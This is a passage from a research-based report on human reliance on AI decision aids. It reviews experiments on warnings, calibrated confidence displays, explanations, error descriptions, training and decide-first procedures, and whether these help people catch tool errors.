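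The model may also explain why telling people about COMPAS's low accuracy had so little effect. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that the tool is right in slightly more than 65% of cases, and that an earlier study found no significant difference in accuracy between it and groups of laypeople. If people think they are about as accurate as the tool, learning its accuracy gives them no strong reason to change how much they rely on it.

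In the model, users know their own accuracy, but few caseworkers do. If an agency tells staff only how accurate the tool is, they can't compare that with how often unaided staff are right on the same kind of case.

The game-show experiment was also unusually favourable to disclosure. The accuracy figure described the same five cases the participant was judging, while a workplace figure comes from past cases, often from somewhere else. And a tool that is right 20% of the time with three options is worse than guessing, so its recommendation of one person is a reason to pick another. Few agencies would knowingly buy such a tool. If an agency discovered that its tool was less accurate than its staff, telling them would be much better than saying nothing, but withdrawing the tool would be better still.

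### An accurate figure that points nowhere

The earlier experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues shows that even a repeated accuracy figure may help little with individual cases. Participants predicted whether each of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. They then saw the prediction of a model the researchers had built to resemble COMPAS, along with a reminder that the model was right for 68% of defendants. Participants could then change their answer.

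That figure came from the county's data as a whole. In the experiment's 50 cases, the model predicted that 18 people would reoffend, and 24 did. Three-quarters of its mistakes were failures to flag people who reoffended. These numbers imply that it made 12 mistakes, missing nine people who reoffended and flagging three who did not.

| The model's prediction | Cases | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
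| Will reoffend | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Will not reoffend | 32 | 23 | 72% |
| All predictions | 50 | 38 | 76% |

So the model did better on these cases than the stated 68%, and it was more reliable when it predicted that someone would reoffend than when it predicted that they would not. A participant who knew this would have checked the predictions that people would not reoffend more carefully. Instead, the advice had a small overall effect, skewed towards predicting that people would not reoffend, where the model made most of its mistakes.

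Two further experiments in the same paper tested ways to get participants to use the model's advice better. Telling them the true outcome after every case did not make them more likely to follow the model, even when its early predictions were mostly correct. Paying them for correct answers did not make them more responsive to it either, but paying them to agree with it did. People can evidently change how much they follow a tool when they have a reason to, but neither feedback nor a reward for accuracy helped them tell which predictions were worth following.

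### Explaining why a tool errs can raise trust in it

Explaining why a tool makes mistakes can make people less careful with it. In a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, students looked at slides of terrain around a US Army base and decided, with help from an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They began by assuming that the aid was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it, even if it was a good aid. But students who had learned why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

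A plausible reason is that an unexplained mistake makes people wonder what else is wrong, while an explained one seems to be under control. Explaining errors stops people from abandoning a good tool after its first mistake, but it also leads them to excuse errors in a poor tool that should have put them off. If an agency tells staff that "the tool sometimes misses things because scanned pages are hard to read", they may forgive the tool instead of opening the scanned pages.

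This result complicates the case for model cards and for training that explains how a tool works. Both usually include reasons for error and are generally meant to make users more cautious. The experiment used students and a simple detection task, so it cannot establish how a nurse or caseworker would react. But it is a good reason to test whether such explanations make users more or less cautious.

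### Why general statements mostly turn reliance up or down

These experiments differ in task and result, but the same explanation fits most of them. A general warning or an accuracy figure applies equally to every output, so it can change only how willing users are to follow the tool overall. Graphic warnings made users less willing, praise of the model's performance made them more willing, and an explanation of errors restored their willingness after a mistake. None of these gave users a better way to find the bad outputs.

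Changing how much people rely on a tool overall is worthwhile when they rely on it far too much or far too little, as with the worst adviser in the game-show experiment or the excellent one for hotel reviews. Most tools in agencies and hospitals are probably in between, better than their users at some cases and worse at others, so relying on them more or less across the board will not help much.

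A warning can avoid this problem if it names something the user can check in the case at hand. The Loomis opinion contains one, though not in the required list. Wisconsin's corrections department had explained that somebody who is young, unemployed, first arrested early in life and has a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. A judge who reads that can check the file for a violent offence. If there is none, the score may still be right, since such a person may be at higher risk than average, but the judge now knows what the score is based on and can ask whether those facts justify the conclusion in this case. The warning that scores are based on group data doesn't help the judge do this, because it is true of every defendant.

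### The study that is missing

All the experiments on warnings and stated accuracy described here used laypeople or students. Raees and Papangelis found that this is typical of the field in their review of studies of appropriate reliance. Judges have taken part in small studies of related questions. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), for example, showed each judge six defendants and explanations of a pretrial risk score. A proper test of disclosure would need many more professionals deciding the kind of case they handle at work.

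The study would randomly assign staff to receive no statement, a general warning, a local accuracy figure, or a warning naming checkable circumstances in which the tool tends to fail. Participants should see the tool's output when they normally would, without having to commit to an answer first. A separate group could work without the tool to measure how accurate staff are on their own. The researchers should test everyone again after several months, because staff who heed a warning at first may stop noticing it.

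Bail and sentencing are poorly suited to such a study because when a judge jails somebody, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended if released. AI summaries of case files would be a better choice because experienced staff can check a summary against the whole file and find its errors. Researchers can then mix sound and faulty summaries into a set of closed cases.

A trial of warnings should compare the change in how often people reject wrong outputs with the change in how often they reject right ones. Suppose staff without a warning catch 30% of faulty summaries, and the agency would consider a rise to 40% worthwhile. To detect that rise reliably, each group must make about 350 decisions on faulty summaries. If one summary in five is faulty and each person reads 20, each group needs roughly 90 people, and somewhat more in practice because one person's decisions tend to be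 similar. A large agency, or several small ones together, could manage this. If the warned staff caught ten percentage points more of the faulty summaries and rejected no more of the sound ones, the sceptics would be wrong about warnings, at least for that job. If they rejected more of both, the warning would have led to extra checking without improving their judgement.

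## Whether showing confidence case by case works better

A warning that applies to every output cannot show a worker which ones are bad. Many tools could do this, at least in part, because they calculate a score for each possible answer before displaying one. For example, a classifier that sorts posts into "hate speech" and "acceptable" gives each label a number between 0 and 1 and picks the label with the higher number. That number is the tool's confidence, and a designer can show it or hide it.

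### Ways to mark a doubtful output

The simplest way to show confidence is as a probability. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) expressed it as a frequency, telling users how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar people. Other designs replace the number with a colour scale or three levels like a traffic light. A tool can also abstain, giving no answer and passing the case to a person when its confidence is below a set level. Language models can also express uncertainty in words.

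Developers can also tell users which kinds of cases a tool gets wrong, for example that it often confuses two particular species of woodpecker. This doesn't require a confidence score, but somebody has to find the pattern first.

Showing a confidence score leaves a different decision to the worker than withholding low-confidence answers does. A nurse who sees "70%" has to judge whether that is high enough to act on. If the tool gives no answer below 80%, whoever set that threshold has already made the judgement for every nurse in the hospital.

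### How a miscalibrated display misleads

Suppose a tool labels 60 of its 100 outputs "90% sure" and the other 40 "60% sure". Its user, deciding alone, is right 70% of the time in both groups. Following the "90% sure" outputs and deciding the other cases alone makes sense if the tool is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

| | Cases | Right with a calibrated tool | Right with an overconfident tool |
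|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs labelled "90% sure" | 60 | 54 | 39 |
| Outputs labelled "60% sure" | 40 | 24 | 22 |
| All the tool's outputs | 100 | 78 | 61 |
| User follows "90% sure" outputs and decides the rest alone | 100 | 82 | 67 |

The user makes 82 correct decisions with the calibrated tool, more than either would make alone. Following the same policy with the overconfident tool, the user makes 67, three fewer than they would make alone, although the two screens look identical. Without the confidence labels, a user who knew that the overconfident tool was right only 61% of the time would have ignored it and done better.

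A useful confidence display must be well calibrated and must also separate the cases the tool gets right from those it gets wrong. A tool that labelled every output "78% sure" and was right 78% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its labels would not help anyone find the errors.

A deployer can correct a miscalibrated score if it has enough past cases with known answers. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, did this with the language model GPT-4o before using it in a fact-checking experiment. They sorted its raw scores for about 42,000 statements into 200 bands and replaced each score with the share of statements in its band that were true. An agency that has never compared its tool's outputs with the right answers can't do this, and can't tell which column of the table applies to it.

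### Confidence displays with good and bad tools

Showing a tool's confidence can help or harm, depending on the tool. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 135 online workers to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each participant classified 192 images, first alone and then with advice from one of three image classifiers. One classifier was less accurate than people on average, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. Roughly half the participants saw only the classifier's top choice. The others saw all 16 categories, shaded from white to dark green according to the classifier's confidence in each.

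The colour display raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, lowered them by 23% with the worst, and had no significant effect with the middle one. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 73% of the time with the best classifier and 64% with the worst. The display also made participants more likely to change their first answer when using the worst classifier, and less likely to when using the best.

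Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect miscalibration, because the worst classifier's confidence was also the furthest from its real accuracy. They did not vary calibration separately from accuracy, so the experiment cannot confirm this. Unlike the plain display, the colour display also showed the classifier's second and third choices, which gave participants more wrong answers to switch to.

A weak tool with a confidence display does not always do harm. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, the same three researchers had given 132 people a similar task and colour scale. Participants did better with the AI than without it, even when the classifier was worse than they were. Everyone saw the colours, so the result does not show what the colours contributed. Unlike the weakest classifier in the later experiment, the weakest one in this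 experiment had been trained on distorted images. A model without that training may well be confidently wrong about such images, which would fit the suspicion about calibration.

### Why better-placed trust may not improve decisions

Zhang and colleagues used a model whose confidence matched its accuracy very well. Their 72 participants saw eight facts about a person from US census data, such as age and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, spread evenly over five levels of model confidence. They predicted first, then chose between their own prediction and the model's.

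Participants who saw the model's confidence followed the model more often when its confidence was above 80%. Those who did not see it followed the model about equally often at every confidence level. The researchers call this improvement "trust calibration", meaning that people trust a tool more when it is more likely to be right. Better trust calibration did not make participants' final predictions more accurate.

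Zhang and colleagues suggest this happened because people and the model found the same cases hard. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of its confidence. Participants seldom disagreed with the model anyway when it was confident, and their own guesses were no better when it was unsure. Similarly, in the 100-case example, if the user is right on only 55% of the cases that the calibrated tool labels "60% sure", deciding those cases without the tool and following it on the rest produces 76 correct decisions, two fewer than following every output.

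So a confidence display can improve decisions only if the user has something to add when the tool is unsure, as a caseworker who has visited the family may. Some participants in the experiment also had a fact the model lacked, the person's marital status, but it made no clear difference. The experiment had only nine people in each of its eight versions, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

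### Less effort, but not enough deference

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (revised August 2026) is much larger. In its first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each statement appeared with the AI's calibrated probability that it was true, and participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

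Participants were right on 73.5% of the statements and the AI on 73.3%, but they were right on different ones. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, participants were right 62% of the time, which is better than chance. When it gave more than 69% or less than 33%, they would have done better to accept its answer. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave 50%.

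Participants overruled the AI mainly because they were too sure of themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would have added only 0.1. Telling users like these their own error rate could therefore be more useful than giving them a better estimate of the tool's. Professionals may differ, since earlier research by Agarwal and others found that radiologists judged their own information well but gave the AI too little weight.

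### The case for automating confident cases

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the AI should decide the cases it is confident about and people should decide the rest. If x is the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, the AI deciding alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the share of statements that people get right when they see x. In their analysis, a person should decide whenever V(x) is higher than the AI's probability of being right.

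When the AI gives an outcome a 50% probability, it has a 50% chance of being right and people are right 62% of the time, so a person should decide. When it gives a probability of 81%, it is right 81% of the time and people about 79%, so the AI should decide. In this experiment, people were more accurate than the AI only when the probability it gave was between 33% and 69%.

V is convex (it curves upward over its whole range), so showing people the exact probability for each case is never worse on average than blurring or hiding it, even though people make less effort when the AI is confident. Suppose half the statements have an x of 0.24 and half an x of 0.81. People who see those figures should be right on about 76% of the statements overall. If they see only the average across all the statements, about 0.5, they should be right on about 62%.

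The researchers then tested five arrangements on a new group of about 2,000 people. The accuracy figures cover all statements, including those the AI decided.

| Who decides, and what people see | Share right |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 72.5% |
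| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without the probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see the probability | 74.9% |

The best arrangement beat both the people and the AI alone. Nearly all of its advantage came from sorting the cases, since showing people the probability on the uncertain ones added a statistically insignificant 0.2 points. This makes sense because a probability near 50% contains little information. When people had to decide every case, the three-level display did as well as the exact number, which is encouraging for designers who want a simple display. But no group saw the AI's answer without any sign of its confidence, so the experiment cannot separate how much of the gain came from the answer and how much from the confidence.

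This policy would be hard to defend for many frontline decisions. It treats all mistakes as equally bad, and it lets the AI decide alone when it is only 69% sure, even though nearly one in three of those answers would be wrong. A child-protection agency could not accept that when deciding whether to visit a family, but it could still use the sorting method to decide where staff should spend most of their time. The participants were also lay people checking politically neutral statements, so V would have to be measured again for nurses or police officers.

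People can add less when the model is better. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o and had web search. It was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements, and the best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o. Combining people and the AI this way would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than using the AI alone. This calculation assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

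### Describing the kinds of case a tool gets wrong

Describing an AI's error pattern can give users a reason to doubt it that a percentage does not. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short statements about a tool's accuracy on particular kinds of case. They recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, some participants worked alone, some had an AI that they believed was 90% accurate, and some had the same AI with descriptions.

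The researchers scripted the AI's answers to control its errors. Each participant saw 30 items. The AI was right 95% of the time on 20 ordinary items, and 40% or 20% of the time on the other ten, which came from two difficult categories, such as similar species of woodpecker. Participants in the third group saw a description beside each of those ten.

People who had both the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. But their overall improvement over people who had the AI without descriptions was not statistically significant in any task. The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart unaided, did worse when the AI gave them wrong answers, and recovered when a description warned them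 that the AI often confused the two.

The descriptions did not significantly help with the difficult reviews. This is surprising because each review was either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time, a user who always picks the opposite answer will be right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues think participants knew the AI was probably wrong but were unsure whether to overrule it. For such cases, it would have been better to tell participants that the opposite answer is usually right than to give them an accuracy figure.

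Participants who saw descriptions also tended to rely on the AI more for the ordinary items, apparently because they took the absence of a warning as reassurance. They were right to do so in this experiment, but at work the cases without a warning would also include those affected by faults nobody had discovered yet.

Staff can also use knowledge of a tool's errors before any case arrives. In "conditional delegation", people decide in advance where they will trust a tool, and it acts only there. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tried this with content moderation. They asked 240 online workers to write at least ten keyword rules each. Most workers could search for a word, see how a model had classified the comments containing it, and add the word if the model seemed reliable. The system would then report a comment only if it contained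 a listed word and the model classified it as toxic. A comparison group wrote rules without the model, so every comment containing a listed word counted as toxic.

The model was trained on Wikipedia comments. On other Wikipedia comments, the combination of rules and model produced a higher share of correct reports than the model or the keyword rules alone. On Reddit comments, where people write differently, the combination still beat the model alone but not the keyword rules alone.

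Conditional delegation suits work with many small decisions, because moderators do not have to check a confidence figure on every post. But its keyword rules do not cover harmful posts that contain none of the listed words. The study's participants were not moderators and spent only about ten minutes on the task, so experienced staff might write better rules. Staff would also need to revise the rules as the language on their platform changed.

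### Explanations are a weaker safeguard

Vendors often offer explanations as protection against errors. An explanation shows what influenced an output, for example by highlighting words in a post or areas of an X-ray. In principle, a user who sees that the model relied on something irrelevant can reject its answer.

In a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Some then saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When clinicians also saw an image showing which parts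 of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, even though the images contained evidence of the model's bias.

Explanations may also add little when the AI is helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 87.7% with an AI prediction. It reached 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but this further gain was not significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is more favourable, but its participants saw only correct advice, so it could not show whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

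Zhang and colleagues compared a confidence figure with an explanation, a chart showing how each fact had raised or lowered the model's income prediction. The confidence figure led people to follow the model more on its better predictions, but the chart did not. Only nine people saw the chart, so this is weak evidence. A plausible reason for the result is that working out how doubtful a prediction is from eight coloured bars takes more skill than reading "6 times out of 10".

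The quality of an explanation matters too. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) asked 454 online workers to moderate 30 posts, some with a written explanation of the prejudice a post implied. Explanations by experts raised overall accuracy from 61.8% to 66.5%, while those by GPT-3.5, an older language model, left it unchanged. The model explained only 60% of the subtly toxic posts correctly, and when it described one of them as a harmless joke, fewer people chose the right action than with no explanation.

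Most explanations support only the answer the tool has given, but a tool can instead show the arguments for and against several answers. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, compared the two designs with 450 people who were reporting illegal posts and had to choose the law each post broke. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right law more often than those who saw one suggestion and a reason for it. When the AI was correct, people who saw the single suggestion decided faster. A busy office would have to weigh the time saved against the additional errors.

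### Errors the tool is sure about

Even a well-calibrated display leaves some errors unmarked. The calibrated tool in the 100-case example makes 22 mistakes, and six of them carry the "90% sure" label. A worker who checks only the doubtful outputs will miss those six. The same model usually produces both the answer and the confidence score, so whatever causes an error in the answer can also distort the score.

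Calibration also cannot reveal that a tool is predicting the wrong thing. The pneumonia model described earlier could have given well-calibrated predictions with high confidence for asthma patients, because they did survive more often. Its confidence scores would not have shown that intensive care was the reason.

Confidence becomes less reliable when the cases change. Lai and colleagues found that only 58% of the Reddit comments their model scored above 0.93 were toxic, though a moderator would have taken such scores to mean near certainty. They had also tried a version of the model on a live Reddit forum, but the moderators asked them to switch it off because it produced too many false reports.

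A tool can lose its calibration even if individual cases look the same. In the earlier example of two offices, a "30%" label beside each flag would be accurate in the first office and far too low in the second, where harm is more common.

A deployer can catch such changes only by checking some of the outputs that nobody doubts. If a tool labels outputs "95% sure", a random sample of 200 with that label should contain about ten errors. Twenty or more would be very unlikely by chance. A deployer who finds that many should recalibrate the confidence display or remove it.

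## Whether training and practice with errors make users more careful

When a tool gives a wrong answer with high confidence, nothing on the screen warns the worker. Employers often rely on training to prepare staff for such errors, but training can mean telling staff that the tool makes mistakes, teaching them how it works, or having them practise on cases where it fails and then showing them what they missed. The DBS lists training among its safeguards for referral summaries, but that could mean any of these.

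### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

Psychologists were comparing warnings with experience long before offices used language models. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students first spent four hours learning to find and fix faults by hand.

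On a second day they learned to use the aid. The researchers warned everyone that it could fail and told them to check it. The aid then handled all ten training faults correctly for half the students and missed two for the others, whom the experimenter gave feedback on how well they had detected the faults. In the test, the aid gave no alert for two of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last one.

The first time the aid failed to flag a fault, 80% of the students who had only been warned overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The second time, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned students had apparently learned from the first failure what the others had learned in training. In a real control room or child-protection office, learning this way would mean missing a case.

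The experience did not reduce the other kind of error. About three-quarters of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost equal numbers from each group. Most of those who followed it had not checked it fully, but about a fifth had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong and still misjudged the evidence.

An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, used the reverse design, exposing participants to wrong diagnoses in training. These participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told it could fail, but they were no more watchful when it reported nothing. So people seem to learn to distrust only the function that failed. A caseworker who has practised finding false statements in AI summaries may be no better at noticing that a summary leaves out a complaint.

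The experiments were small, with about a dozen students in each group. Their results are still more encouraging than those of a later review by Parasuraman and Manzey. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The findings are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated, since nearly a fifth of the students with experience still missed the first silent failure.

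### Why experience needs feedback

Staff who use a tool every day can learn from its errors only if they find out about them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the early conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer with some participants and for the wrong one with others.

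When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them only 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the assistant that had always been right and 48% for the one that had always been wrong, so talking at length with the wrong one had not made people more wary of it. The questions were hard enough that an earlier group of students got only about half of them right, so participants could seldom tell by themselves that the assistant was misleading them.

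Feedback on a single case usually does little to change how reliable people say an AI is. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each used an AI for 30 tasks. After each task, they learned whether the AI had been right and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, the estimate did not change. Biswas and colleagues note that people may have rounded their answers or left small changes unreported, so this doesn't necessarily show stubbornness. Leaving the estimate unchanged can also be nearly correct. If somebody's estimate of 80% rests on the equivalent of ten earlier cases, one more success should raise it only to 82%, though one failure should lower it to 73%. People revised their estimates more often when the outcome was further from what they had expected.

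People can also see several errors and still react too little. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error and 21 cents after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and who didn't mind risk, should have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five.

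Practice only on cases that the tool gets right could even do harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Every participant started with ten correct suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how much those contributed to the drop in accuracy. But new users get a similar introduction when a vendor demonstrates a tool on cases chosen to go well.

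Many frontline jobs provide feedback slowly or not at all. A screener in Allegheny County would have to wait two years to learn whether the outcome the score predicts had occurred. A DBS caseworker handles about 75 referrals a month, so if 2% of the summaries contained a serious error, the caseworker would receive one or two of these a month and would learn of the error only by noticing it. An employer can make up for this by building practice sessions from closed cases for which experienced staff have established the right answer.

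### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could choose whether to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual reference sources. Half the physicians got ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

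Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the reasoning. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the group with sound advice and 76.1% of the time in the group with flawed advice. These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the flawed advice did not affect scores on those cases, it lowered reasoning scores on the other three by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the averages also include people who may never have seen the errors.

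The trial is good evidence that physicians who have taken a substantial course can still be badly misled. It does not show that the course was useless, because it included no untrained physicians, who might have done even worse. It also had no group working without AI, so the difference between the groups combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of the good advice the other group received. A trial that randomly assigned physicians to take the course or not, and then gave them all a mix of sound and flawed advice, would show whether the course helps, which is the question employers face.

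Medical students seem to have the same difficulty. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, studied students who had not yet begun their clinical placements. AI helped most where the students' own diagnoses were weakest, but they did not appear to tell reliably when its influence was helpful and when it was harmful. Hayden and colleagues suggest coursework on AI and its limitations, combined with practice on cases and a discussion led by faculty. This suggestion is reasonable but needs to be tested separately.

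So far, the effects of teaching people how a model works have appeared mainly on questionnaires. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played a language model being trained averaged 55 on self-rated AI literacy, compared with 51 for a comparison group. People who feel better informed may not necessarily catch more errors, and the 2003 experiment with camouflaged soldiers showed that understanding why an aid fails can make people trust it too much.

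Workers benefit from knowing something about how a tool works, especially what it predicts. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that child-welfare workers were unsure how to combine a tool's predictions of long-term risk with their own assessment of a child's immediate safety, something a general course on AI would not have taught them.

### Whether professional skill protects people

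Knowing the job well may do more than AI courses to make users careful. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 223 dermatologists rated 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. They first rated each image without help, then saw an AI's rating and could revise their own. The dermatologists averaged 15 years' experience, and the researchers had told them the AI was about 80% accurate.

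The dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3% when the AI's advice was correct and fell by 7% when it was wrong. Most of the advice was correct, so their overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point, from about 64% alone. If they had followed the AI on every image, they would have been right 79% of the time.

| When the dermatologist and the AI disagreed | Cases | Changed to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
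| AI right, dermatologist wrong | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| AI wrong, dermatologist right | 569 | 82 (14%) |

These doctors rarely over-relied on the AI. They mostly ignored its advice, and were slightly more likely to give way to it when it was wrong. A course that made them more sceptical would have prevented at most 82 mistakes. It would not have reduced, and might have increased, the 1,245 cases in which they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice.

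Küper and colleagues also measured which personal traits were linked to better reliance. Dermatologists who trusted the system more accepted more of its correct advice but were worse at keeping their own correct answers. More experienced dermatologists showed the opposite pattern. Like the general warnings described earlier, trust and experience affected how much dermatologists relied on the system but didn't improve their judgment of when to rely on it. Enjoying technology, feeling in control of it, and enjoying mental effort made no significant difference, so a course that mainly makes staff comfortable with AI probably won't improve their reliance.

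Other studies found that professional skill helps more. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* simulated breast-cancer decisions with 20 radiology residents and found that those with a higher level of radiology training had about a tenth of the odds of automation bias. The sample was small, and the residents read descriptions instead of real images. Experience also helped in the mammogram experiment, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Employers that give an AI tool to their newest staff because they need the most help should therefore expect those staff to be the least able to catch its errors.

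### Teaching users where the tool fails

Mozannar and colleagues tried a more specific kind of training in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). Their method compares people's past decisions with the AI's results to find groups of cases where people trust the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group with a phrase such as "clear and uncongested highway during the night".

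Each group of cases has its own short lesson. The learner sees an example case with the AI's output, makes a decision, and finds out whether they and the AI were right. They then see a description of the group, how accurate people and the AI are on it, and more examples. At the end, the learner repeats the lessons they got wrong.

The researchers tested the lessons with online workers looking for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, with about 50 people in each condition. All of them first read a card, similar to a model card, that gave the AI's accuracy as 78% overall, 90% for images with more than five traffic lights, and 62% for those with one to four. People who had only the card and the AI were right 77.2% of the time, no better than people working alone (78.5%). Those who also took the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, and took about six seconds an image instead of eight.

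This is one of the clearest successes for any kind of disclosure, because the card already gave both groups much of the same information. The lessons may have made that information usable. However, a simpler course with practice and feedback but no descriptions reached 80.4%. That was not significantly better than the card alone, and it was too close to the 82.6% reached with descriptions to show that the descriptions made the difference.

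The lessons made no difference in a second task, in which people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. They were right about 75% of the time whether or not they had taken the lessons. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons had little to add because the AI was much more accurate than people working alone (73% against 53%), and because its written explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty. Showing the learned advice beside each output did not help in either task. In the question task, people who saw this advice without taking the lessons did about five points worse, though the result was only weakly significant.

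An agency could copy the approach without the algorithm. It would need a few hundred past cases with known answers, a record of what staff decided while using the tool, and someone to look for patterns in the mistakes.

### Making users decide first

A procedure can change when users see an AI's output, whereas training tries to change how they think about it. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such procedures, which they call cognitive forcing functions, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. Others saw it immediately with an explanation, and some of these participants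 were also shown the AI's confidence when it was unsure.

The table shows how often the 199 participants picked the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing procedures substantially reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these figures imply that when it was right, people under a forcing procedure answered roughly 67% of questions correctly instead of 72%. On the questions the AI got wrong, they were still right much less often than people who had no AI. The three procedures did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works best.

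Participants also found the forcing procedures more complex. On questions the AI got wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The procedures mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, and these people also liked and trusted the procedures less than others did. Deciding first also takes longer, because the worker has to reach a full decision unaided and then review the tool's. An agency that bought the tool to save time would lose most of the saving.

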